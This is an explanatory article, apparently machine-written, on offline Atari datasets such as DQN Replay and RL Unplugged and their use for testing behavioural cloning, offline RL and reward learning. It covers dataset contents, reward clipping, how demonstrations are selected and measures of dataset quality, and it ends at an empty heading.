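# Offline Atari datasets as tests of imitation and reward learning: DQN Replay, RL Unplugged and what their results show

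## Background: learning to play from recordings

DQN Replay and the Atari part of RL Unplugged are large public recordings of a DQN agent playing Atari 2600 video games. A DQN agent is a program that learns a game by using a neural network to estimate how many points each joystick move will eventually bring. Researchers use the recordings to train other programs, which cannot play the game during training. Some are trained to copy the recorded play, some to play better, and others to infer from the recordings what the player was trying to achieve.

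Recordings appeal to researchers because live practice can be expensive or dangerous. Healthcare, recommendation systems and autonomous driving already have logs of past decisions, and a half-trained program may do harm while gathering new experience there. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2019) introduced DQN Replay with these settings in mind. Atari is an inexpensive substitute where bad moves do no harm, and researchers can run the finished program in the game to measure its score. DQN Replay holds about 50 million recorded steps from each of five agents on each of 60 games.

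### The Arcade Learning Environment

The software behind this work is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), introduced by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. ALE wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and gives every game the same interface. At each step, the program receives a screen image 210 pixels high and 160 wide, returns one of 18 actions, and then receives a reward, typically the change in score since the previous frame. The 18 actions combine nine joystick positions, three on each axis, with the button pressed or not. An episode runs from a reset to the end of the game. Bellemare and colleagues named imitation learning among the intended uses of the platform, although their own benchmark programs either learned from reward or planned ahead with the emulator.

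The console draws 60 frames a second. The DQN agents that generated the DQN Replay dataset chose an action on every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, and the emulator repeated that action in between. They based each choice on four recent images, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving. Each image was shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels.

The original console also had no source of randomness. The same button presses from the same start always produce the same game, so a program can score well by memorising a sequence of presses and ignoring the screen. To address this, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) proposed sticky actions in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. At each step, the emulator has some chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The chance was 25% for the agents in DQN Replay. It is also 25% in the current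 standard versions of the games, according to the *Environments* page of the Farama Foundation's official ALE documentation.

### Policies, returns and Q-learning

A policy is a rule for acting. Given a situation s, it assigns a probability π(a|s) to each available action a. What a policy earns from some moment onwards is its return, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

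return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the agents that made the recordings used 0.99. With this value, a point that arrives 100 decisions from now, or six to seven seconds later, counts for about 0.37 of a point today. Discounting applies only during training; as Machado and colleagues note, researchers evaluate the result by the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode.

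Next comes the action value, Q(s, a). This is the return to expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. A program with the true action values would have nothing left to learn, since it could simply take the action with the largest value every time. Q-learning estimates these values from experience. Each step of play supplies a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′, and from these the program computes a target:

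y = r + γ · (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

It then moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards y. Researchers call y the Bellman target, after the Bellman equation, under which each true action value equals its own target on average. If the game ends at that step, the target is just r. Otherwise, y includes the program's own estimates, so the targets change as the program learns, unlike the right answers in ordinary supervised learning, which are fixed before training starts.

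Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table of values, so *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) used a neural network that takes in the stacked images and outputs one number per action. This is the deep Q-network (DQN). Training reduces the squared difference between y and Q(s, a). The program stores its recent steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, partly because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and partly because its latest behaviour would otherwise dominate the training. The version of DQN that produced the recordings also computes y with a second copy of the network, updated less often, to keep training stable. The 2013 replay memory kept only the latest million frames, while DQN Replay is in effect a replay memory from which nothing was discarded.

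Reward clipping during training also affects the recorded play. Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1 so that the same learning rate would suit every game. They acknowledged that the agent then cannot tell a large reward from a small one. The agents in DQN Replay also learned from clipped rewards.

The other is exploration. A program that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find out that a different one is better. DQN therefore follows an ε-greedy ("epsilon-greedy") rule, taking a random action with probability ε and the top-rated one otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. For DQN Replay, Agarwal and colleagues lowered it to 0.01, so even the best play in the recordings includes a random choice about once in a hundred decisions.

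The Bellman target does not depend on who chose action a, or why, so Q-learning can in principle learn from steps that another player produced. Without this property, there would be little point in training a Q-learning program on another agent's recorded steps.

### Three tasks on one recording

The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page describes a game in which the player controls the right paddle against a computer opponent on the left, gaining a point when the ball passes the opponent and losing one when it passes the player's own paddle. The game normally uses only six of the 18 actions. ALE confusingly labels the paddle's two directions RIGHT and LEFT, although the paddle moves up and down.

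Suppose the ball is heading for the right-hand edge, above the paddle. The recorded agent chooses RIGHT and the paddle rises. The score does not change, so the dataset records this step as the images, the action RIGHT, a reward of 0 and the next image. Forty decisions later the ball passes the opponent, and that step has a reward of 1.

**Behavioural cloning** (BC) is the task of copying the demonstrator, meaning whoever or whatever produced the recorded play. The learner gets the images and the answer RIGHT, but no rewards. It must output a probability for each of the six actions, and training reduces the loss

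L = −log π(a|s),

where a is the action the demonstrator took. A learner that gave RIGHT a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11, and one that gave it 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.3. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) applies exactly this loss to DQN Replay data.

The loss does not account for the consequences of a mistake, so it penalizes a wrong guess made while the ball is at the far side of the screen as much as one that loses the point. The learner may also rely on something that coincides with the demonstrator's choices but does not cause them, a fault known as causal confusion. In the 2021 experiments, Pong policies came to rely on the score digits at the top of the screen. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), describes how small errors add up as a slightly wrong copy drifts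 into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it performs even worse.

In **offline reinforcement learning** (offline RL), the learner receives the whole step, including the reward, and must find a policy that earns as many points as possible. A Q-learning program must output an action value for each of the six actions. At the Pong moment, the recorded reward is 0, so RIGHT can get credit for the later point only through a chain of Bellman targets. With γ = 0.99, a point 40 decisions later is worth 0.67. Offline RL can also use bad play, because a recorded miss with a reward of −1 is evidence about what to avoid, whereas a BC learner would copy the miss.

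The difficulty comes from the actions that the recorded agent did not take. The recording doesn't show what LEFT would have earned, yet the Bellman target takes the largest value over all the actions, including LEFT. Suppose the network overrates LEFT. A program with access to the game would try it, miss the ball and correct the estimate. An offline learner can't try it, and its mistake can spread into the targets for earlier steps. Agarwal and colleagues identify this mismatch between the learner's choices and the recorded ones as the reason researchers consider offline RL hard.

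**Reward learning** turns the problem around. The learner does not get the points, and what it must output is a reward function: a rule that assigns a number to each situation, or to each situation and action. When it works from demonstrations alone, the task is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain the contrast with cloning as one between "how" an expert acts and "why". Other kinds of reward learning start from rankings or judgements. In one method that they describe, the learner receives trajectories (the recorded sequences of play from whole episodes) in order of quality, and adjusts its reward function until

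total reward of the worse trajectory < total reward of the better trajectory

holds for the ranked pairs. In Pong, a comfortable win would have to add up to more than a heavy defeat. Given a reward function, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy to maximise it.

Many reward functions can explain the same play. A player who raises the paddle to meet the ball could be rewarded for beating the opponent or just for touching the ball. Both rewards favour the same action at that moment, but a program that maximised touches would do best to keep the rally going and never win a point. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every policy equally good.

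Atari at least allows a check on the answer. The game has a real score, which researchers can withhold during training and use afterwards for grading. (The word "hidden" is a little generous in the case of Pong, where the running score stands on the screen in large digits unless somebody masks it.)

### The human-normalised score

A point in Pong is not worth the same as a point in another game, so researchers rescale scores before comparing them. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, a short account of DQN from Google DeepMind, give the usual formula:

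human-normalised score = 100 × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A human-normalised score puts random play at 0% and the reference human at 100%. For the game H.E.R.O., Bellemare and colleagues reported 712 points for random play, 6,087 for a human and 6,459 for their best learning program. The program beat random play by 5,747 points and the human beat it by 5,375, so the program's human-normalised score is 107%. The choice of human can change this percentage a great deal. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner, while Kumaran and Hassabis used a professional games tester.

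### When the demonstrator is a program

Imitation learning began as a set of techniques for mimicking human behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report that the term now covers learning from any proficient agent, "human or otherwise". The recordings in DQN Replay and RL Unplugged come from artificial agents.

Researchers can check whether a reward learner has correctly inferred a DQN agent's objective, such as scoring points in Pong, because that objective is written into the agent's code. But IRL typically assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour is close to the best available for some reward function. This is roughly true by construction for a well-trained DQN agent, but much less obvious for a person, who may want to see the next level, try something silly or finish quickly. People also bring outside knowledge to the game. Kumaran and Hassabis point out that a newcomer to Breakout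 already knows how a ball bounces off a wall, while DQN starts with only pixels, a set of actions and the score.

The agent's objective is also not quite the same as the score. It maximised clipped and discounted rewards, so a 10-point reward and a 200-point reward both counted as 1. A reward learner that recovered this objective perfectly could still look mediocre when researchers compare its results with the real score.

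Points sometimes fail to capture what people care about in a game. Machado and colleagues warn that an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what human players would consider the main goal. Bellemare and colleagues found something similar in Tennis and Double Dunk, where the best of their simple baselines and learning programs was the one that did nothing, because it never lost a point. A faithful copy of such behaviour would match its score, and a correct inference would show that the player was avoiding lost points, but neither would satisfy a person who wanted to see tennis played.

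Some results on these datasets probably apply to learning from any recordings. For example, an imitator that drifts into unfamiliar situations will do badly no matter who made the recordings. Other results may depend on having a demonstrator that pursues a single score, which the researchers know and can check their results against. It is unclear which findings would still hold if the player were a person whose aims nobody has written down.

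## What the datasets contain and how they were recorded

To create DQN Replay, Agarwal and colleagues trained each DQN agent from scratch on a single game for 200 million frames, which is the usual training length in Atari research and equals almost 39 days of continuous play. Together the agents produced about 15 billion steps.

The five agents for a game had the same settings and differed only in their random seeds, which fixed the network's starting weights and the chance events during play. Agarwal and colleagues treat them as five repeats of one experiment, training a new program on each recording and averaging the scores. For imitation, it may be better to treat them as five different players. Chance events early in training can lead two agents to play differently, so a learner that trains on all five recordings may find different actions for nearly identical screens.

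### Fields, files and size

*DQN Replay Dataset*, the project's web page by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, lists four fields for each step: the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. The steps are in the order the agent experienced them, so a user can reassemble whole games or extract one stage of training, such as the last, when the agent was most skilful. Each episode covers all the player's lives, up to a cap of 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play.

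The four fields leave out some information that would help in studying the agent. They don't mark which actions were random or include the agent's action values, which would show how strongly it preferred the chosen move. They also don't include a saved emulator state, so nobody can return to a recorded moment and try another move.

The files are in a public Google Cloud bucket, and a single command downloads either everything or one game. Researchers who need data that isn't in the files can rerun the published training code, which requires another 200 million frames per agent. The project page doesn't list the download size, but it can be roughly estimated from the number of images. An 84 by 84 image takes up 7,056 bytes before compression, at one byte per pixel.

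| Portion of DQN Replay | Recorded steps | Images before compression |
|---|---|---|
| One million steps | 1 million | 7 GB |
| One run | 50 million | 353 GB |
| One game, all five runs | 250 million | 1.8 TB |
| All 60 games | 15 billion | 106 TB |

Atari screens consist mostly of flat areas in one shade and compress well, so the files should be much smaller than the uncompressed images. Even so, few research groups will want the whole collection, because a single run has about 3.5 times as many images as ImageNet, the large photo collection that researchers use to train image-recognition programs.

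### The Atari part of RL Unplugged

*RL Unplugged* (Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues, 2020) collects offline datasets from several kinds of task, including simulated robots and Atari games, in a common format. The Atari part uses the same protocol as DQN Replay, with a DQN agent, sticky actions and five runs of 50 million steps per game. The two papers share two authors, Agarwal and Norouzi, but it is unclear from *RL Unplugged* whether its Atari data are DQN Replay's own runs in a new format or new runs under the same protocol. Either way, the same kind of agent, trained in the same way, generated both datasets, so a result that holds on both is hardly an independent replication.

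The format is more convenient. Each entry contains a situation s, an action a, a reward r, the next situation s′ and also the next action a′. In the Atari part, a situation is a ready-made stack of four images. The next action allows a different training target from the usual Bellman target:

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here the learner uses the value of the move that the recorded agent made next, instead of the largest value over all moves. It therefore estimates how well the recorded agent plays, and never has to guess the value of a move missing from the recording. Each entry also includes its episode's number and total reward, so users can select steps from high-scoring games.

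Like DQN Replay, RL Unplugged is in a public Google Cloud bucket. Each Atari run is split into 100 files, so a researcher can test a program on one file before downloading more. According to a list on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, RL Unplugged is also available through TensorFlow Datasets, Google's catalogue of ready-to-load data. *RLDS* (Ramos and Hussenot, 2021), an article on Google's tools for sharing such data, describes the Atari set as data of "a synthetic agent playing Atari games".

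### Raw or clipped rewards

The documentation of the two datasets does not make clear whether the reward field holds the actual change in score or the clipped value of −1, 0 or 1 that the agent learned from. Agarwal and colleagues list clipping among their agents' settings but do not say whether rewards were clipped before or after they were stored. Clipped values seem more likely, because DQN trains on its own replay memory and their dataset is a log of that memory. Gulcehre and colleagues state that they left the reward calculation of the original environments unchanged, but this statement covers their whole collection, and their Atari settings include the same clipping.

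A user can quickly check whether rewards are clipped by looking for values other than −1, 0 and 1 in a game with larger rewards. Clipping can reverse the order of two episodes. Suppose one episode has three rewards of 200 points and another has ten rewards of 10 points. The first scores 600 and the second 100, but their clipped rewards add up to 3 and 10. Anyone who added up the clipped rewards to select the best episodes, or to rank episodes for training a reward learner, would prefer the wrong one. Clipping does not distort the final test score of a policy as long as researchers run the policy in the game and count real points.

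### The games that dropped out

RL Unplugged covers 46 of DQN Replay's 60 games, nine of them for tuning. Gulcehre and colleagues kept a game only if the DQN agent that generated the data did significantly better than random play, which ruled out 12 games. DQN played very badly in four of these: Asteroids, Bowling, Tennis and Tutankham. The other eight are hard-exploration games: Berzerk, Elevator Action, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Skiing, Solaris and Venture. Air Raid and Journey Escape were also left out because they are not in the usual list of 57 Atari games.

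Exploration is hard when random moves seldom lead to a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room of ladders, ropes and a rolling skull before earning any reward. DQN explores mainly by making occasional random moves, which are very unlikely to produce such a long sequence of correct moves. Agarwal and colleagues report that the fully trained agent did worse than random play on Skiing and Solaris.

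Leaving these games out makes sense for a test of imitation. A perfect copy of near-random play gets a near-random score, so scores would not distinguish good imitators from bad ones. Scores normalized so that random play is 0% and DQN is 100% also become erratic when DQN's raw score is close to random play's.

But the choice of games depends on how well the demonstrator did, which limits what an average over the 46 games can show. The average covers games in which trial and error finds points fairly easily, and these are probably also the games in which the agent's behaviour reveals most about the score. In Skiing the agent had the same objective as in the other games, but it played so badly that a reward learner assuming competent play would probably infer the wrong objective. People often fail at what they are trying to do, so a method for learning what people want would need to handle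 such cases. RL Unplugged leaves out the clearest examples, which DQN Replay still includes.

The standard for including a game was not especially high, either. Double Dunk and Ice Hockey are among the 46 games, although every program that Gulcehre and colleagues trained offline on these two lost on average.

### D4RL-Atari and newer collections

The DQN Replay files follow the layout of Dopamine, Google's software framework for reinforcement learning research, and are awkward to use without it. D4RL-Atari, a small Python package, makes them easier to use without Dopamine but adds no new gameplay data. According to Ecosyste.ms' *d4rl-atari*, an index entry that reproduces the package's documentation, the package downloads Google's files on request and returns a million steps at a time as plain arrays of observations, actions, rewards and end-of-episode flags.

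Users choose a game, one of the five runs and a stage of training. "Mixed" means the first million steps, "medium" the steps between nine and ten million, and "expert" the last million. These names refer only to when the steps were recorded, so the "expert" slice contains bad play in games that DQN never learned.

Stacks of four images for a million steps would take more than 26 GiB of memory, mostly for duplicates, because each image appears in up to four stacks. D4RL-Atari saves around 20 GiB by storing each image once and building the stacks from pointers to it. According to the index entry, the code last changed in October 2023. The package can supply a game only while Google keeps the original files online.

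Minari, the Farama Foundation's library of offline datasets, has Atari recordings from a different kind of agent. Its Pong set, which Younis documents in *Expert*, contains ten episodes and 14,790 steps played by an agent trained with PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm. DQN Replay has about 17,000 times as many steps of Pong, but Minari's images are in colour and at full size, and the set can be downloaded with a one-line command.

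Sticky actions are off in this recording, so the emulator always carried out the agent's chosen move. They are also off in the test environment that Minari supplies, so an imitator could in principle do well there just by memorising button presses.

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found Minari's Atari datasets too small for their planned comparison of algorithms. They used Minari's generation code to record new ones with 100,000 states per game, which is still only a five-hundredth of a single DQN Replay run. They excluded datasets that contained almost no reward, leaving 52 Atari games in the analysis. Unlike RL Unplugged, they released the excluded datasets with the rest, so other researchers can study what happens when the demonstrator fails.

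### What a recorded action means

In DQN Replay, each action that a behavioural cloning program has to predict is either the move that one version of a network rated highest at that moment or a random move.

During recording, the agent updated its network's weights after every fourth decision, or about 12.5 million times in a run, and the longest episodes span more than 6,000 updates. The dataset can therefore contain different moves for the same Pong screen. The agent may have learned something in between, or two moves may have had almost equal values, so that a small update reversed their order. The second case is probably common when the ball is far away and the choice of move hardly matters. If the recorded move is RIGHT half the time and LEFT the other half, a cloning program gets the lowest loss by giving each a probability of 0.5, even if every version of the network ranked one move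 above the other.

Exploration adds actions that reflect no preference at all. Agarwal and colleagues took their settings from Dopamine. The agent first collected 20,000 steps before it began to learn, and ε, the probability of a random action, then fell to 0.01 over 250,000 steps. A random draw sometimes lands on the top-rated action anyway. In a game with 18 actions, the share of recorded actions that differ from the agent's preference is therefore

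0.01 × 17/18 ≈ 0.0094,

or slightly under 1%. In Pong, with six actions, it is 0.83%.

The beginning of a run is much noisier. Suppose that ε was 1 for the first 20,000 steps and then fell in a straight line. The expected number of random actions in the first million steps is

20,000 + 250,000 × (1 + 0.01)/2 + 730,000 × 0.01 ≈ 154,000,

or about 15%. D4RL-Atari's "mixed" slice covers exactly this period. Over the full 50 million steps the share is only 1.3%, because the noisy phase is so short.

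Even a perfect imitator can't predict which action a random draw will select, so the cloning loss has a minimum above zero. For a fixed network that always rates one of 18 actions clearly highest, the best prediction gives that action a probability of 0.9906 and each of the others about 0.0006, which makes the average loss 0.08. A higher training loss doesn't necessarily mean that the imitator is poor, since the network that generated the data changed during training and could choose different actions for the same state at different times.

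Random actions do limited harm to cloning. They are drawn uniformly, so with enough data the agent's preferred action is still the most common one on each screen. They may even help, because the recordings then show how the agent plays on from positions it did not choose, and an imitator needs such examples when its own small errors add up. Agarwal and colleagues lowered ε to 0.001 when they measured scores, so the published DQN scores come from play with slightly fewer random actions than the recordings contain.

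Sticky actions can change which action the emulator carries out, but not which one is recorded. Suppose an agent that has been moving LEFT in Pong now chooses RIGHT. There is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats LEFT instead. The agent has no direct sign of this, so it stores RIGHT together with a next image in which the paddle has moved left. RIGHT is still the correct answer for behavioural cloning, which aims to copy the agent's choices. The mismatch matters more to a program that learns how actions change the screen, or to one that infers the player's actions from the images alone and could easily mistake the repeated LEFT for the agent's choice.

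The recorded and executed actions can differ only when the agent switches to a new action. If it switched on 40% of its steps, they would differ on about 10% of all steps. The mismatch is usually brief if the emulator draws again for each of the four frames a decision covers. The new action then misses the first frame a quarter of the time, but misses all four only 0.4% of the time.

### A demonstrator that resembles the learner

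All the behaviour in DQN Replay and RL Unplugged, including RL Unplugged's robot tasks, comes from agents that researchers trained online, with free access to the task and its rewards. The logs that make offline learning attractive in medicine or driving come from other sources, such as human decisions and hand-written control programs, and may be harder to learn from.

DQN's choice of action depends only on the last four images, its current weights and an occasional random draw. An imitator given the same four images therefore has all the observations the agent used to make that choice. A human player remembers what went wrong in the previous life and may be following a plan, so the same four images can lead to different moves for reasons the images don't show. The imitator in an Atari experiment is also often a network similar to the agent's, so it can probably represent the agent's policy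 closely, which may not be true of a human player's policy.

Offline RL also gets an advantage from these recordings. In the games that DQN learned, the later part of a run contains many complete episodes of good play, and a learner may do well by finding and imitating them. A log of people with various aims may contain no episode worth imitating from start to finish, so the learner would have to combine useful parts of different episodes.

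## Choosing which play counts as a demonstration

Neither DQN Replay nor RL Unplugged marks any of its play as a demonstration. The files contain whole training runs, so a researcher who wants to test imitation or inverse reinforcement learning has to decide which part of a run the learner should copy. Papers often cover this choice in one sentence, but it affects how good the demonstrator looks and which methods do well. It can also let the learner benefit from the score, which researchers withhold until grading.

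### Selecting by date

One option is to use the last part of a training run. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* uses the last 20 or 50 trajectories of each game as expert demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the last k million frames, which they describe as near-expert data with some randomness. D4RL-Atari's "expert" data is also a late-training slice, of a million steps.

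These slices vary widely in size. The last 20 trajectories of Enduro, a racing game, contain 169,767 steps, while the last 50 of Frostbite contain 24,043. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) labels the final 10% of episodes as expert, which comes to 5 million steps if episodes are equally long throughout a run. The last 50 trajectories of Breakout contain 63,799 steps, so one paper's "expert" Breakout data can be nearly 80 times as large as another's.

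Selecting by date relies on the agent having improved during training, which researchers know from its scores. The leak is small, since it is only one fact about the run, and most people would expect a learning agent to improve anyway. But the assumption can fail. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer et al., 2021) trained DQN agents in six small environments and recorded the final policies as expert data. In one of five runs on Space Invaders from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari-like games, the agent's best policy averaged 25.17 points, but the "expert" data averaged 2.28, below the 2.83 of random play.

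A similar problem can arise in the full-size games. RL Unplugged leaves out Private Eye because DQN plays it poorly, but *Object-Aware Regularization* includes it among its 27 games and counts the game's last 20 trajectories as expert demonstrations.

### Selecting by score

Another option is to keep only the episodes with the highest returns. This removes bad play from any stage of training, and it would have excluded the failed Space Invaders agent. Omi and colleagues include a common baseline of this kind, behavioural cloning on data filtered by percentile of return. Such a filter is fair in a comparison with offline RL, which also uses the recorded rewards.

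Filtering episodes by return is unfair when the learner has to manage without the score. A date filter uses one fact about the run, whereas a return filter needs the result of every episode. For example, a Pong player might want to beat the opponent or might just want to touch the ball. If the tester keeps only comfortable wins, long rallies that end in a lost point become rare, and beating the opponent looks like the more plausible aim. The reward learner has not seen any scores, but the tester has used them to remove evidence for the wrong answer, that the player just wants to touch the ball.

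Filtering episodes by return also selects for luck. Suppose one fixed policy scores 100 in half of its episodes and 300 in the other half, purely because of sticky actions and random moves. If a tester keeps only the better half, the demonstrations will average 300. A perfect copy of the policy will average 200 and appear much worse than its demonstrator.

Clipping rewards adds to the risk of choosing the wrong episodes as demonstrations. Tatematsu and Wachi say the rewards in the DQN Replay data they used were clipped to between −1 and 1.

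### One checkpoint or the whole run

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrator as a single fixed policy. No useful slice of DQN Replay quite fits this description, because the agent kept updating its network. The last 50 Breakout trajectories span about 16,000 updates, and the last million steps span 250,000. Late updates probably change the agent's play only a little. Still, a tester who needs a truly fixed player has to freeze a trained agent at some checkpoint and record new play. The tester can then also choose how much the agent explores. (Picking the checkpoint with the best score would be another selection by score.)

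At the other extreme, the learner gets the full replay data. No information leaks through selection, because the tester selects nothing. But much of the play comes from an agent that was still learning, so a cloning program copies a mix of good and bad play, and an IRL method that assumes near-optimal play is wrong about its data. The full data suits methods that can tell good play from bad, using the recorded rewards or other information such as the order of the episodes, since later play is usually better.

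### How much data, and from which stage

Agarwal and colleagues tested how much of the replay data offline RL needs. They used two variants of DQN. QR-DQN estimates a range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average, and REM trains on random weighted averages of many value estimates. They kept 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% or all of the data, drawing whole trajectories at random so that each sample had the same mixture of early and late play as the full run. With 10% or more, both methods performed about as well as a fully trained DQN agent on most of the five games tested, but performance fell drastically with 1%.

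Ten percent of a run is 5 million steps and 1% is 500,000, which is still several times the 24,000 to 170,000 steps per game in the cloning experiments of *Object-Aware Regularization*. But the two tasks are hard to compare, because a random 1% contains play from every stage of the run. An offline RL program has to use the rewards to work out which play is good, while a cloning program given a late slice can copy all of it.

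Benchmark tables also differ in the amount of training data. *d3rlpy* (2021), a paper on a software library for offline RL, reports Atari scores for training on 1% of the data, so they are not comparable with scores from full runs.

In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues trained the same methods on only the first 20 million frames of each run. This is again 5 million steps, but from a period when the agent played much worse than it later did. On most of the 60 games, both methods beat the best policy the agent had reached by that point. So a learner that sees rewards can outperform the mediocre play it learns from if the data is large and varied.

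### One player or many

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) trained a DQN agent for 10 million steps on each of nine Atari games, froze it, and recorded another 10 million steps of its play. The agent took random actions with probability 0.2 in 80% of episodes and with probability 0.001 in the rest, so that the recordings would include both exploration and the agent's best play. DQN, QR-DQN and REM all did poorly when trained offline on these recordings. QR-DQN did best of the three but still generally scored below the noisy agent that had produced the data.

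The two studies differ in some details. For example, Agarwal and colleagues trained the programs in their data-reduction experiments for about six times as many updates. But neither a shortage of data nor a shortage of random actions can explain the difference. About 16% of the actions in the single-player recordings were random, assuming long and short episodes were equally common in both exploration settings. A similar estimate for the first 5 million steps of a DQN Replay run gives about 4%.

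The recordings lacked a variety of players. An agent that keeps learning tries many strategies and follows each for long enough to reach new parts of a game. A fixed agent that presses a random button usually goes straight back to its old strategy, so offline programs trained on its play are more likely to overrate actions that the recordings hardly cover. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the best-performing methods also had stable value estimates, which fits this explanation.

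The same researchers adapted a method called BCQ to Atari. BCQ clones the recorded player and then lets a Q-learning program choose only among actions that the clone considers plausible. If G(a|s) is the clone's probability for action a in situation s, the program may choose a only when

G(a|s) / (the largest G(a′|s) over all actions a′) > 0.3.

BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning at a threshold of 0 and pure imitation at a threshold of 1. It beat every other method on all nine games, but on most of them it only matched the recorded agent playing without noise. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that BCQ was doing something closer to robust imitation.

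A short calculation suggests why. If a game has 18 actions and the player explores with probability 0.2, it takes its preferred action with probability 0.8 + 0.2/18 ≈ 0.811 and each of the others with probability 0.2/18 ≈ 0.011. The ratio is 0.014, far below the threshold of 0.3, so an accurate clone would rule out everything except the preferred action and leave the Q-learning part with no other actions to choose from. In full replay data, several actions can pass the threshold on the same screen because different versions of the agent preferred different moves. Recordings of one fixed player are therefore good for testing whether a method can copy, but they give it little opportunity to improve.

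Diverse data does not guarantee success either. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), which introduced BCQ for simulated robots, reports that standard methods produced unstable value estimates on these tasks, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the failures occurred even with large and diverse datasets. When they trained a newer standard algorithm on data from an entire robot training run, it clearly outperformed the agent that had collected the data. They conclude that the choice of algorithm matters along with the size and diversity of the data.

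### Measuring quality and coverage

A tester can describe a slice with numbers instead of a label such as "expert". Schweighofer and colleagues propose one measure for how well the recorded player scored and another for how much of the game the recording covers. Trajectory quality (TQ) has the same form as a human-normalised score, with the best policy found during training in place of the human:

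TQ = (average return in the dataset − random average) / (best policy's average − random average)

State-action coverage (SACo) counts the distinct pairs of situation and action:

SACo = (unique pairs in the dataset) / (unique pairs in a replay dataset of the same size)

SACo is a simple stand-in for the entropy of the player's visits,

H = −Σ ρ(s, a) · log ρ(s, a),

where ρ(s, a) is the share of steps on which the player is in situation s and takes action a. The entropy is highest when every possible pair is equally common. An estimate of H from a dataset can never exceed the logarithm of the number of unique pairs, so a recording with few unique pairs cannot have high entropy.

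Schweighofer and colleagues generated five kinds of dataset for each environment. The figures below are for the first run of MinAtar's Breakout, with 2 million steps per dataset. The returns and counts are the ones they reported, and the two measures are calculated using the formulas.

| Dataset | Average return | TQ | Unique pairs | SACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.51 | 0.00 | 16,218 | 0.26 |
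| 80% random, 20% expert | 0.80 | 0.02 | 18,351 | 0.29 |
| Expert with 20% random actions | 4.91 | 0.25 | 38,326 | 0.61 |
| Full replay | 9.53 | 0.52 | 62,737 | 1.00 |
| Expert | 13.59 | 0.75 | 5,809 | 0.09 |

The expert's recording has the best scores but by far the poorest coverage. Random play also covers less than the replay data, because a random player rarely survives long enough to see the later parts of the game. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes the same trade-off, in which random play shows many different actions but only in the situations it can reach.

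Schweighofer and colleagues then trained nine methods on 150 such datasets. Behavioural cloning did better as TQ rose and depended little on SACo, while DQN and its variants needed high SACo. Methods that stay close to the recorded policy, including BCQ, did well when either measure was high. In a small grid game with moving obstacles, the choice of dataset determined whether cloning or offline DQN looked far better. On a scale where the best online DQN policy scores 100%, cloning reached 2% with random data and offline DQN reached 100%. With expert data, cloning reached 90% and offline DQN 12%.

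Two other papers report broadly similar results. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) reports that offline DQN needed coverage even when the data were rich in reward, while CQL, which deliberately keeps its value estimates low, worked with good trajectories alone. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) applied TQ and SACo to factory scheduling, where coverage mattered more than quality. It adds that neither number measures whether a dataset has enough examples near the situations a good policy would visit.

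Schweighofer and colleagues tested their measures on MinAtar but not on full Atari games, where SACo would probably be less informative. Two stacks of Atari images count as different situations if a single pixel differs, so exact repeats may be rare in any slice. The link between unique pairs and exploration also assumes a game without chance events, and sticky actions break this assumption. SACo uses no rewards, which is an advantage in tests with a hidden score. TQ uses rewards, so choosing a slice by its TQ would leak the score, although a tester can safely report TQ after the experiment.

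Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, looked for a way to judge a dataset without training a policy on it. The simplest candidate is the average reward, but a few very large rewards can inflate it. Another is the average action value. They also considered the average advantage, which is how much an action's value exceeds the recorded player's average value in that situation. This seems an odd choice, since with accurate estimates it would be zero for every dataset.

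Their own proposal, the Bellman-Wasserstein distance, compares the recorded player with random play. It first estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect if the recorded player takes action a and then carries on as usual. It then pairs recorded actions a with random actions a′ in the same situations, looking for the pairing with the lowest total cost, where each pair costs

Q(s, a′) − ‖a′ − a‖².

On datasets of simulated walking robots, this distance predicted the performance of offline RL methods better than the simpler measures did. Asadulaev and colleagues did not test it on Atari, where it would need some changes because its second term is the squared distance between two actions. That makes sense for the forces in a robot's joints, but there is no obvious distance between moving left and pressing the fire button. Like TQ, the measure also depends on the recorded rewards.

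### What "expert" means for an agent that plays badly

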